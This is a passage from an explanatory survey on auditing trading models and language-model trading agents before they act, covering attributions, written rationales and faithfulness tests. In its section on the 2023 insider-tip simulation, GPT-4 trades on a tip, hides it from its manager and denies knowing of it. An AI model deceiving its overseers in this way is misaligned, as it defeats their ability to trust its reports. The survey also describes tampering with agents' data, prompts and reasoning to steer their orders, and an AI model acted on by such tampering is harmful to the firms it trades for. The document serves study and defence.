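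Specialists disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with cause. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one can give implausibly large values to highly correlated inputs, as in the third row of the table. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values can help reveal proxies, such as a lender's stand-in for race. However, conditional values require an extra model of how the inputs are related. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also found them highly sensitive to sparse data, and data is sparse in unusual markets, when a firm might most want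 an audit.

The interventional version seems the better default for an audit before the model acts, because the checker mainly needs to know which inputs the program used. A firm worried about proxies for forbidden information would need a separate test for them.

Neither version prevents copies from diluting each other's credit. Suppose order imbalance adds 2 basis points, bringing the forecast to 6, and the firm flags any trade for which one input supplies more than half of the forecast. With a single momentum input, momentum supplies 4 of the 6 and the trade is flagged. With the second model in the table, M1, M2 and order imbalance supply 2 each, and the trade passes. The firm can fix this by treating M1 and M2 as one input, but only if it knows they are copies. Removing one copy and retraining the model would not show how much momentum matters. As *Feature Importance* (2023) notes, dropping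 an input that has a perfect copy does not reduce accuracy, so each copy looks unimportant when tested alone.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an input that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one. It does not show how common such cases are in trading models.

### Attributions in market data

Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, applied TreeSHAP to boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The models forecast the prices of five cryptocurrency futures three seconds ahead. The data were quotes and trades from the Binance exchange at one-second intervals from January 2022 to October 2025. They computed the attributions on data that was not used in training.

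The main inputs were similar for all five coins, from Bitcoin to the far smaller ROSE. The most influential were order imbalance, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the distance of recent trade prices from the midpoint of that gap. More buying pressure raised the forecast, but the effect tapered off as the pressure became extreme, which fits existing theories of how prices form. A pattern this stable could show a checker what a normal forecast looks like. How much each input contributed is less certain, because order imbalance and the distance of trade prices from the midpoint are correlated.

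The attributions did not separate the models that made money from those that didn't, and a checker who approved trades because the inputs looked sensible would have approved them for all five coins. In one simulation, the program bought and sold immediately at the best available prices. It beat simply holding the coin by a statistically significant margin for three of the five coins. The other two were Bitcoin, where it earned 13 percent a year against 83 percent for holding, and Litecoin, where it earned 7 percent against 53. In another simulation, the program posted its own quotes and waited for others to trade with it. It did not significantly beat holding for any coin. The simulations ignored delays in sending orders, which would probably have made the results worse.

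During a market crash on 10 October 2025, a large buy order appeared near the top of Bitcoin's order book, the forecast jumped, and the program immediately acted on it. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk point out that someone could place a fake order to trigger trades in this way. An attribution for that forecast would probably have listed order imbalance, which was also the main reason for the program's ordinary trades. The contribution might have been unusually large, and a checker could have looked for that. But the program's forecasts also went far outside their normal range when it made a profitable bet on the price falling in the same crash, so an alarm for unusual size could have stopped that trade too.

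Naviglio and Lillo used attributions to replace the black box. Their network gave most of the weight to the latest trade and the latest price change. If the latest trade had left the price unchanged, the network predicted that the price would move in the direction of the trade. If the price had already moved, it predicted that this effect would weaken or reverse. The researchers found these patterns broadly similar to averages computed directly from the data, although the network seemed to exaggerate some of them.

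They then wrote the patterns into an equation with only two inputs, the signed volume v of the latest trade and the latest price change r:

forecast = a + b × tanh(c × v) + sign(v) × [d − e × tanh(g × |r|)]

The constants a, b, c, d, e and g are fitted to the data, and tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens. The term with b gives the effect of the latest trade, and this effect levels off as trades get larger. The bracket reinforces the effect when the price has hardly moved and works against it when the price has moved a lot. A checker can compute each part separately to see which one produced the forecast.

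This equation explained 8.5 percent of the variation in price changes, averaged over the ten shares, compared with 7.1 percent for the network and 5.0 percent for the linear model. It beat the linear model for every share and the network for seven of the ten. The most accurate of the three for this task was therefore one that people can read, which supports Rudin's position. The method also fits her advice, since she accepts using black boxes to discover patterns but objects to relying on them for the final decision.

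The result comes from ten shares in one month, and the researchers removed the most extreme observations before fitting the models. An audit would matter most in those extreme conditions. The network was fairly small, and both it and the equation used only past prices and trades. A fund whose model uses hundreds of inputs, or news text, may not find such a compact replacement. Still, the study shows that a firm shouldn't assume a readable model will be less accurate without trying to build a good one.

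### Asking a language model which inputs matter

A firm using a language model might ask it which inputs matter instead of calculating their influence. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers with SHAP values for four open-weight models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. It used three financial datasets: bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayments, and expiring licences of finance staff in Hong Kong.

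Each model first estimated a probability for each case, such as the chance that a company would go bankrupt. In separate prompts, the researchers named one input at a time and asked the model whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset and checked whether higher values of the input had raised or lowered the model's estimates. Random guessing would agree with SHAP a third of the time.

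| Model | Average agreement, answer only | Average agreement, answer with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Asking for an explanation raised every model's average agreement, but agreement did not rise on every dataset, and Mistral's fell from 35 to 20 percent on bankruptcy. Disagreements also remained for the inputs that most influenced the estimates. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers follow the inputs' names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest testing this by replacing the names with neutral codes.

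The comparison is indirect because the researchers asked about each input in general, without showing the model a particular case. The model may have described why it thinks companies fail instead of how it made its own estimates. SHAP is also an imperfect standard here, because the researchers estimated each value from only four random orderings of the inputs, and company accounts contain many correlated figures. The models were also small and, on average, predicted the outcomes only modestly better than chance, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current trading agent would explain a particular order. They are still a good reason not to accept a language model's list of important inputs in place of an attribution.

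### From the model to the market

An attribution shows how a model uses its inputs, but people often read it as evidence about the outcome itself. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, which explains a forecast by fitting a simple model to similar cases, and found that 42.5 percent of them made this mistake. For instance, a paper might conclude that an input causes customers to leave when the analysis showed only that the model's predictions depend on it. In leading journals, the figure was 16.1 percent.

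To find out how often this inference goes wrong, Wang and colleagues created 81 artificial datasets with known relationships, trained an accurate model on each, and compared its SHAP values with the true relationship. The two matched well on average, but in the worst cases the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the inputs and the true ranking fell to about 0.5. More accurate models generally gave better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good one. Correlation between inputs worsened the explanations more than any other property of the data.

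On each dataset, the researchers also trained ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than 3 percentage points. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Both rankings could be faithful, because the two models may have used the data differently. Noisy data makes it more likely that different models will be about equally accurate, and market returns are very noisy. Even Naviglio and Lillo's best equation left more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. When an attribution credits a forecast to momentum, another model with an equally good record might make the same forecast from different inputs.

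Wang and colleagues found that when equally accurate models agreed on the ranking of inputs, the ranking was more likely to be right, with a correlation of 0.79 between agreement and correctness. A firm could train several models before deployment and compare their attributions. Strong disagreement would be a reason not to treat any one model's explanations as facts about the market. This comparison applies to a dataset as a whole, so it can't show whether a model's reason for placing a particular order is sound.

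### What a checker can use

Suppose a model proposes a sale with an expected gain of 6 basis points, and the attribution assigns 5 of them to the price of an index future. If the firm also records the age of each input, the checker can see that this price is three minutes old, rerun the model with the current price, and stop the sale if the gain disappears. The firm could treat an input from a forbidden source the same way, as long as the model receives it as a separate input.

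An age check would also catch the old price, but the attribution shows whether that price mattered. In a model with 300 inputs, some may be slightly out of date at any time, and a firm that blocked every order with a stale input might hardly trade. With an attribution, it could block only the orders that depend heavily on a stale input. The Shapley values don't need to be very precise for this, because an input that supplies 5 of 6 basis points should stand out under most reasonable choices of baseline, unless the model spreads the weight across several copies of that input.

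If the price is current and the firm permits its use, the attribution helps the checker much less. The link between the future and the share might be a real feature of the market or a coincidence in the training data, and the attribution would look the same either way. The firm needs tests on new data to tell which it is.

An attribution also doesn't show what a trade is for. A spoofing program may respond to the same prices and volumes as an honest one, and its plan to cancel orders is not among its inputs. Ordinary trades can be confusing for the same reason. If a fund's holding of a share has grown too large, it may sell some even though its model expects the price to rise. An attribution of the forecast would then give the checker reasons to buy, because the reason for the sale lies in the step that sets position sizes.

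## The reasons that language-model traders write down

A language-model agent's rationale can state the purpose of a trade in plain words before the order goes out, which an attribution cannot do. The firm gets this text without running a separate explanation method, so it looks like a convenient source of explanations for a pre-action audit.

### From the news to the order

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes a simple agent that manages a simulated portfolio using live prices and news. At each step the agent receives its current holdings, the latest prices, and the titles and summaries of recent news articles. Software computes returns and volatility from the prices and picks out the news relevant to each market. The prompt also includes a fixed number of earlier observations, which serve as the agent's memory. The model then writes its analysis and rationale, followed by a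 list of target weights. Each weight is the fraction of the portfolio's value to put into one asset or keep in cash, and the weights add up to 100 percent.

Arithmetic turns the weights into trades:

shares to hold = portfolio value × target weight / price

Suppose a portfolio worth $10,000 includes 20 shares priced at $100, and the model proposes a weight of 35 percent for them. The target is 35 shares, so the agent needs to buy 15.

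In many systems the proposal then goes through a risk layer, a set of pre-trade controls on positions. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tests agents with TradeArena, software whose risk layer can shrink a proposed position, block it or attach a warning. If the layer caps every position at 30 percent, the target falls to 30 shares and the agent buys 10. An execution step then sets the order's type, limit price and how long it stays open.

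The model wrote its rationale for buying 15 shares, but the firm buys 10. The rationale can explain the proposal, while the cap explains why the firm buys 5 fewer shares and the execution step explains the limit price. Xia and colleagues warn researchers not to treat target weights as executable orders when measuring an agent's performance, and the same caution applies when explaining its orders.

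The model writes its rationale for a particular trade before placing the order, so a person or program could read it and stop the trade. It is uncertain whether the rationale faithfully reflects how the model chose the trade. Yu and colleagues say that reasoning before acting makes the agent transparent, and that people can analyse its trades as rational responses to the market. But a model can write a reason first and still choose the portfolio weights on other grounds.

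### Agents in retail accounts

Retail investors can now use such agents. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its platform to trade shares. Each agent works in a separate account and can use only the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Robinhood's launch statement (2026) lists safeguards including limited account access, fraud detection and a way to disable an agent instantly. In September the company added a version that runs inside its mobile app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*.

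By early October more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and their agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. The company gave these figures at an event in Houston, as reported in finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). The launch statement predates the figures, so we can use it to confirm how the product works but not how many people use it.

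Robinhood had 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September (Robinhood, 2026), so roughly one in 190 had such an account. The tool figure works out at about 200 uses per account per day, but a use might be a price lookup, so there could be far fewer trades.

Customers can preview an order's details before it is executed, according to the Miami Herald. But they have to rely on what the agent writes to learn why it chose the trade.

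### The insider tip of 2023

The best-known warning about relying on the reasons a model writes down is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In their simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented firm. The model's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and the model searched for promising trades but found none. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

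GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. It then had to report the trade to its manager, and in about nine out of ten of those runs it left out the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no.

The model also had a space for private reasoning, where it often openly weighed the tip against the risk of breaking the rules. A checker who read that text before the trade could have stopped it, whereas the report gave only an ordinary reason for the purchase. A firm planning an audit therefore has to decide which of the model's texts the checker reads. Reading the private reasoning is not a complete safeguard, because the model still sometimes traded on the tip and concealed it when the researchers removed that space.

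Firm instructions against insider trading made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it. The rates come from one 2023 model in a situation designed to tempt it, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would do the same. Researchers have since reused the scenario to test whether they can detect the deception from a model's activations. Later studies of trading agents have mostly looked at more ordinary failures, in which the written reasons are wrong or incomplete and the agent has no apparent motive to hide anything.

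### What the reasons mention

Yu and colleagues ran agents based on 21 language models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The agents managed one portfolio of 15 US shares and cash, and another of contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price reflects the probability of an event. A separate language model read each day's reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned news, past prices or the agent's current holdings.

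In both markets, the agents mentioned news most often, followed by past prices and then holdings. They cited news more when trading on Polymarket and price trends more when trading shares. Many texts mentioned more than one source. These counts don't show how much any source influenced the portfolio weights, because an agent could mention a news item every day and choose the same portfolio without it.

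The rationales can also be too vague to check fully. During a rise in technology shares in late August, the agent based on GPT-4.1 wrote that it was increasing its exposure to Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta because of strong earnings momentum and positive analyst views. A checker could look up the earnings and confirm that the weights had risen, but couldn't judge from this rationale whether the size of the increase was justified, because it would fit an increase of 2 percentage points as well as one of 20.

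To find out whether the agents were trading at random, the researchers recalculated the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from k days earlier. If an agent moved half its money into cash on Monday, for example, a two-day delay would make the move take effect on Wednesday. The measure was:

Δₖ = cumulative return with a delay of k days − cumulative return without a delay

The delay should make no systematic difference to an agent that picks its holdings at random. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2 percent as the delay grew. For shares, a two-day delay barely changed the average return, raising it by 0.03 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents responded to current information. The Polymarket result supports this better than the result for shares, and neither included trading costs. Even a large effect would show only that the agents' choices were timely. An agent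 whose written reasons had nothing to do with its choices could pass the same test.

A Polymarket contract on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 shows what reading a rationale can add. On 13 October, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire to betting on one, after Ukraine's president said that a deal in Gaza gave hope to Ukraine and after reports that the US had shared intelligence to help Ukraine strike Russian energy targets. The price hardly moved and the agents made nothing. On 17 October, after news that Ukraine's president had visited the White House, most of them increased the bet, and the price rose.

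A checker who only verified the news would have approved both trades. A more demanding one might have asked why help with strikes on Russia would make a ceasefire more likely. The checker could have seen this weak argument in the text before the trade, but not in a list of weights. But the White House visit was only somewhat stronger evidence, so a checker strict enough to stop the first trade might also have stopped the profitable one.

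### When the agent has the wrong facts

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed one part of a trading agent at a time and left everything else unchanged. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and actions as it goes, and a procedural agent, which follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks on past data from one October, with no trading fees. Undisturbed, the adaptive agent gained 7.81 percent.

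Giving the adaptive agent real news raised its return to 11.59 percent and its largest position from an average of 26 percent of the portfolio to 43 percent. When the researchers replaced the news with invented stories and left the prices unchanged, its return fell to 5.26 percent, but the stories still gave it reasons for large bets, and its largest position averaged 41 percent.

The researchers also tampered with the agents' instructions and records. When they reversed the directional cues in the adaptive agent's prompt, its trades increased from 47 to 391 and its return dropped to 0.89 percent. Its return was 1.88 percent when they added fake transactions to the file where it looked up its past trades.

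The most instructive test gave the agents false data about their current holdings. The researchers made the adaptive agent's data show that it held none of a particular share, however much it had bought. It kept buying, and at one point that share made up 63 percent of the portfolio. A rationale such as "Buy, because the portfolio has none of this share" could have faithfully described the agent's reasoning every time, even though it would have been false after the first purchase. The error didn't show in the agent's results, because the share did well and the agent's return rose to 9.83 percent. The procedural agent's data had the opposite error and showed a holding that never shrank, however much the agent sold. It kept selling shares it no longer owned, which was possible because the test allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), and it lost about 61 percent in a rising market.

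In another test, a fake data service reported to the adaptive agent that Microsoft and Apple had fallen by about 60 percent. The agent spent 78 percent of its cash on the two shares. The next day the service reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent reasoned as if it still held nine Apple shares that it had just sold, and it decided to do nothing. A checker could have found the mistake by comparing the reasoning with the account. But an audit that starts only when the agent proposes an order would have missed it, because there was no order.

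These results show that a sensible argument is weak evidence for a trade unless someone checks the facts independently. They come from a single month and from deliberate interference, so they don't measure how often such errors arise on their own.

### Signs of trouble in the text

If rationales reflect how an agent is deciding, they might change before it loses money. Xue looked for such changes in agents that made 52 weekly decisions about a US share index, Bitcoin and Ether. Xue converted each written plan into a list of numbers, so that similar plans had similar numbers, then used effective rank to compare the four plans before each marked point of loss with the agent's normal plans. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent ways a set of plans varies.

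The eight runs included 80 points of loss. The plans varied in fewer ways before 97.5 percent of these points under one conversion method, and before 85 percent under another. The variety of the agents' vocabulary hardly changed, so they weren't simply repeating words. Xue interprets the pattern as the agent's decisions narrowing, similar to tunnel vision in people.

This is less useful as an early warning than it sounds. Losses occurred at ten points in a run of 52 decisions, so the four decisions before each point could include as many as 40 of the 52. Xue also marked these points after the losses had happened, which someone checking the plans at the time could not do.

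Xue then asked three models for target weights only, with no rationale. The table shows how accurately a simple classifier could distinguish decisions made before the largest loss from normal ones. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | From the text | From the weights, with a rationale requested | From the weights, with no rationale requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 55.1% | 86.4% |
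| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 63.6% |

When the models write no rationales, there is no text in which to measure the sign. The planned positions show a strong sign only for GPT-5.5, and only when it writes no rationale. For the other two models, the planned positions are not much better than guessing, with or without a rationale.

When the models wrote rationales, the text changed much more clearly before losses than the planned positions did. The market probably looked different in those weeks, and the text may have reflected that more than how the models chose positions. A firm could still monitor the text for unusual patterns, but these would not explain any particular order.

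### Two good reasons for the same bet

Reasons that are each acceptable on their own can together produce a bad portfolio. Xue had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro allocate money among 51 US stocks every hour for 40 trading hours. A risk layer capped each stock at 8 percent of the portfolio.

At one step GPT-5.5 proposed a combined weight of 160 percent of the portfolio for Alphabet's two classes of shares, GOOGL and GOOG. Their hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994, where 1 means perfect proportion. The risk layer cut the pair to 9.5 percent. GPT-5.5 also proposed 160 percent for the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron, whose correlation was 0.905, and the layer cut that to 6.5 percent. Gemini proposed 100 percent for the Alphabet pair and 100 percent for the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's. The rationales mostly described each company's momentum or sector, and rarely mentioned diversification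 or how the shares moved together.

If two shares are equally volatile and a fund splits its money evenly between them, the volatility of the mixture is:

volatility of each share × √((1 + correlation) / 2)

GOOGL and GOOG have a correlation of 0.994, so holding both instead of one reduces volatility by less than 0.2 percent. If their correlation were about 0.22, the average for the 51 shares, holding both would reduce volatility by 22 percent. A checker reading a separate rationale for each share could find both sound and approve what is almost a single bet of twice the size.

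GPT-5.5 gave the two pairs identical totals, which is consistent with scoring each share separately. In each pair, a fixed limit caught a problem that the written reasons had missed. Xue also counts how often the risk layer reduced a position: 2,924 times for GPT-5.5 and 1,200 for Gemini, compared with 357 for a standard optimiser that takes correlations into account. These counts are less convincing than the individual pairs, because the layer also made 2,040 reductions to a portfolio that spread its money evenly.

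### False reports to the agent

An agent's reasons also depend on what the system tells it about its past trades. In another test by Xue, each agent in one group had a prompt that included a report of how often the risk layer had reduced or blocked its proposals, along with its rejected orders and trading costs. A second group received placebo reports with the same headings but made-up values, and a third received no report. The table shows how much the risk layer still had to change the agents' target weights late in the run. If an agent planned to put 60 percent into Bitcoin and the layer allowed 35 percent, that would add 0.25 to this measure.

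| Model | True report | Placebo report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.235 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.504 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| GLM-5 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.592 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

Four of the five models made smaller corrections with true reports than with placebo reports, although the difference was tiny for GLM-5. Xue argues that placebo reports can make an agent sound aware of risk while cutting the link between its words and what happened to its trades. The evidence is indirect, because Xue measured the agents' positions and how their plans varied, but not how cautious the plans sounded.

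The returns are harder to interpret. Gemini lost 30.8 percent with true reports and 20.9 percent with placebo ones. But it lost 19.9 percent with true reports in a related test, so the difference between the first two runs could be chance. In the related test, Xue also gave three models false reports of severe problems, and all three planned smaller positions late in the run than with true reports. Claude's planned positions fell from 99 to 89 percent of the portfolio. Someone who can alter these reports may be able to change an agent's trades without touching its market data.

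### Checking a reason against the record

Comparing the rationale with the data would reveal several of these errors. Xue automated this check and applied it to 52 decisions by each of two models. It flagged claims about news or other events that were not in the prompt, forecasts that went against the latest price move, high confidence based on weak evidence, and false statements that there had been no earlier problems. One model had 18 decisions with a high score for unsupported claims, and the other had 3. Xue did not compare the flags with human judgement, and some may be unfair, since a trader can have good reason to buy after a fall.

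High-scoring proposals were not riskier than the others. For the first model, the risk layer intervened in 83 percent of the high-scoring decisions and 91 percent of the others. Checking the facts therefore can't replace position limits.

Xia and colleagues recommend order numbers and data fingerprints, which would make this check more systematic. They worry that a language model asked to explain a trade afterwards may invent a strategic reason for a random failure. A data fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code.

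Suppose an agent explains an order by saying that the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was unusually wide at 8 cents. The firm saves the market data from that moment in a log that nobody can edit. An auditor recomputes the data's hash to confirm that it is the original, then looks up the prices. The claim about the gap is true if the best buying price was $39.96 and the best selling price was $40.04, but false if they were only 1 cent apart.

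Xia and colleagues suggest this for narratives written after a trade, but the data already exist when the agent proposes one. A firm could number each proposal, save the prompt, holdings and prices with it, and have a program check the cited facts before sending the order. This would catch a rationale that cites news the agent never received, or one that counts shares the agent has already sold.

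The check can't detect errors in the saved data. Yan and colleagues fed an agent false prices, and a snapshot of what the agent received would have preserved them. An auditor replaying that snapshot would have accepted $200 as Microsoft's price. The false holdings would have passed too. To detect either, an auditor needs a second source, such as another price feed or the broker's record of the account.

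An agent may have traded for another reason even when every fact in its written explanation is right. In the 2023 simulation, GPT-4 could have told its manager about a real market trend, and an auditor with the order number and the saved prices would have confirmed it. If the snapshot included the colleague's message, the auditor would also learn that the model had received the tip, but not whether the tip caused the purchase. The auditor could test that by running the model again on the same data without the message and seeing whether it still bought the shares.

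## Testing whether a written reason caused the trade

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by rerunning the model without the tip. They have several other tests, and nearly all of them also involve changing one thing, rerunning the model and checking whether the decision changes. Most of the evidence comes from games, quizzes and artificial puzzles. The finance studies so far mostly test forecasts, not orders.

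### How a sensible reason can be the wrong one

Suppose a language-model agent proposes selling 50,000 shares at $40. Its prompt contains the company's latest quarterly report, a week of prices, the fund's holdings and, by mistake, a confidential memo about next quarter's profit. The agent writes: "Quarterly profit fell 12 percent. Weak earnings tend to push a share down for several days. Sell 50,000."

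A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far. When the agent writes the number 50,000, that number can depend on its earlier sentences about earnings. It can also depend directly on the memo, the falling price, or what the model learned about the company in training, and the agent's written reason may omit some of these.

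Models sometimes leave real influences out of their written reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues swayed models' answers with irrelevant cues, which the models did not mention.

Agreement between an agent's written reasons and its orders doesn't show that the reasons caused the orders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that the stated plans of AI agents in a simulated market predicted whether they would be net buyers in the next period, and concludes that the agents' reasoning translates directly into their trades. But that evidence is a regression, and an agent that was already going to sell because of the memo would also write a plan to sell.

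### Does the order follow from the reason?

The easiest check, which doesn't require rerunning the agent, is to compare the order it sent with the order its own numbers and rule imply. If the two differ, the written reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the trade.

Wang applied this check to language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Each agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the cost of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule it was using, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the cost, raise if the chance was more than 5 percentage points above the cost, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42 percent chance against a cost of 16.7 percent. The rule required a raise, but the model called and explained that its hand was only marginal.

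Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in about 11 percent of decisions, and in all but one of those 218 cases it was more cautious than the rule required. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate. Another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, made the same error in only 3 percent of decisions.

The agents nearly always carried out the decision they had stated. When Wang read Haiku's decision from a labelled line, the action differed from it in 0.7 percent of cases. When software searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4 percent, because the agents mentioned several options before choosing one. A firm that wants to compare rationales with orders should therefore make the agent state the direction and size on a separate line.

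In the share sale, the agent might write that it sells the full 50,000 shares whenever the expected gain is at least twice the trading cost. It might then estimate a gain of 6 basis points and a cost of 2, but order a sale of only 10,000. A program could catch this mismatch before the order went out. An order for 50,000 would pass the check whether or not the memo had influenced the estimate of 6.

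### Cutting the reasoning short

If an agent's written reasoning produces its decision, stopping the reasoning early should change the decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a simple game. The model had to cross a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, the researchers forced it to choose a move immediately and recorded the probability it gave to each direction.

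The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence that announced the final move, and in all but one of these the preference had settled before that sentence. About half of the reasoning therefore typically came before the decision and could have shaped it, while the rest came afterwards.

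An auditor could cut the agent's rationale for a share sale after each sentence and ask the agent for an order at that point. If the agent sells 50,000 shares before it writes the sentence about earnings, that sentence did not cause the sale, although the quarterly report in the prompt may have. If the agent holds until the sentence appears and then sells, the sentence probably contributed. The auditor should also try a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any extra text has the same effect.

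The result of removing the rationale altogether is harder to interpret, because asking for an explanation can itself change a decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared language models' choices between risky options with and without explanations. A one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more rational by an economist's standard, but their choices were often less rational with a long mathematical explanation than with the single sentence. So if the agent sells 50,000 shares with a rationale and 20,000 without one, writing an explanation changed the order, but the earnings may have had no effect. If the order stays the same, the agent did not need the text, but the text could still accurately describe what the model computed.

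### Replacing a step with its opposite

*Project Ariadne* provides a notation for changing one step of the reasoning. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, treats the answer a as a function of the prompt q and the reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ:

a = f(q, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

An intervention on step k is:

do(sₖ = s′ₖ)

The term "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that the tester forces the step to be s′ₖ, whatever the model would have written. The model then writes the remaining steps afresh and gives a new answer, a*. The faithfulness score is:

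φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

S measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the answer hardly changed, which Khanzadeh counts as a failure of faithfulness if the replacement was a strong enough contradiction.

In the share sale, s₁ is "Quarterly profit fell 12 percent" and s′₁ is "Quarterly profit rose 12 percent". If the agent then buys or holds, the order depends on what the step contains. If it still sells 50,000 shares, φ is 0.

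Khanzadeh tested an agent built on GPT-4o with questions that were not about trading. He reversed the first reasoning step, and another model judged how similar the answers were. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92 percent of general-knowledge cases, 96 percent of science cases and 20 percent of mathematics cases, and in 77 percent overall, from 30 pieces of reasoning. These percentages are hard to rely on, because the paper also describes a set of 500 questions, and the three subject rates can't all have come from 30 cases.

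An agent's answer may also stay the same because the agent corrected the step that the tester changed. In one case, the tester made the agent start from a denial that people cause global warming, and the agent still ended with nearly its original answer. The model knew the accepted answer and could have corrected the false step, so the result does not show that the true step played no part in the original run, although Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the written reasoning does not produce the answer. Similarly, if a tester changes "profit fell" to "profit rose" in a trading agent's reasoning, contradicting the company's report, the agent ought to go back to the report. If it still sells, the auditor should read the steps it wrote after the change to see whether it made that correction.

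Work on improving reasoning raises a similar doubt about how much individual steps matter. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that the available evidence supports every step of the reasoning. Its question-answering agent finds and repairs unsupported steps before it acts. On one set of questions, the repairs reduced the share of unsupported steps from 38 to 9 percent, but the share of exactly correct answers was almost the same, at 44.0 percent without repairs and 43.7 percent with them. Many of the repaired steps may have had no effect on the answer, although some answers could have changed without changing the average.

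Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. They then demanded a move immediately, so the model had no chance to correct the claim. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

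This shows that an added sentence can redirect a decision, but the sentence named a move without giving a new reason for it. The trading equivalent would be to add "The correct order is to buy". If the agent then bought, the auditor would know that the agent's orders follow its text, but not whether the earnings affected the decision.

### Borrowing the reasoning from another decision

A transplant replaces the model's reasoning with reasoning it wrote for a different decision. Okcu and colleagues made 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They also made 396 control pairs in which the reasoning and the prompt agreed. They took the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the borrowed reasoning and then forced a move.

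The model mostly followed the borrowed text. It gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the reasoning was cut off, and the move that belonged to the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. With 90 percent of the reasoning in place, its first choice matched the reasoning in 68.9 percent of mismatched pairs and 98.5 percent of controls. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8 percent of cases. This is also a security problem for a trading firm, because someone who can insert text into an agent's reasoning may be able to steer its orders.

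To test the share sale, an auditor could take the agent's reasoning from a quarter when the same company reported strong earnings and the agent bought, place it under the current prompt, and ask for an order. If the agent buys, its written reasoning can outweigh the facts in the prompt. If it sells, it may have relied on the prompt or noticed that the borrowed figures were wrong. The grid decisions all used one layout, so reasoning borrowed from one would have fitted another's prompt better than most trading rationales would. Neither trading result shows that weak earnings caused the original sale, because the transplant changes every reason at once.

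### Changing the fact behind the reason

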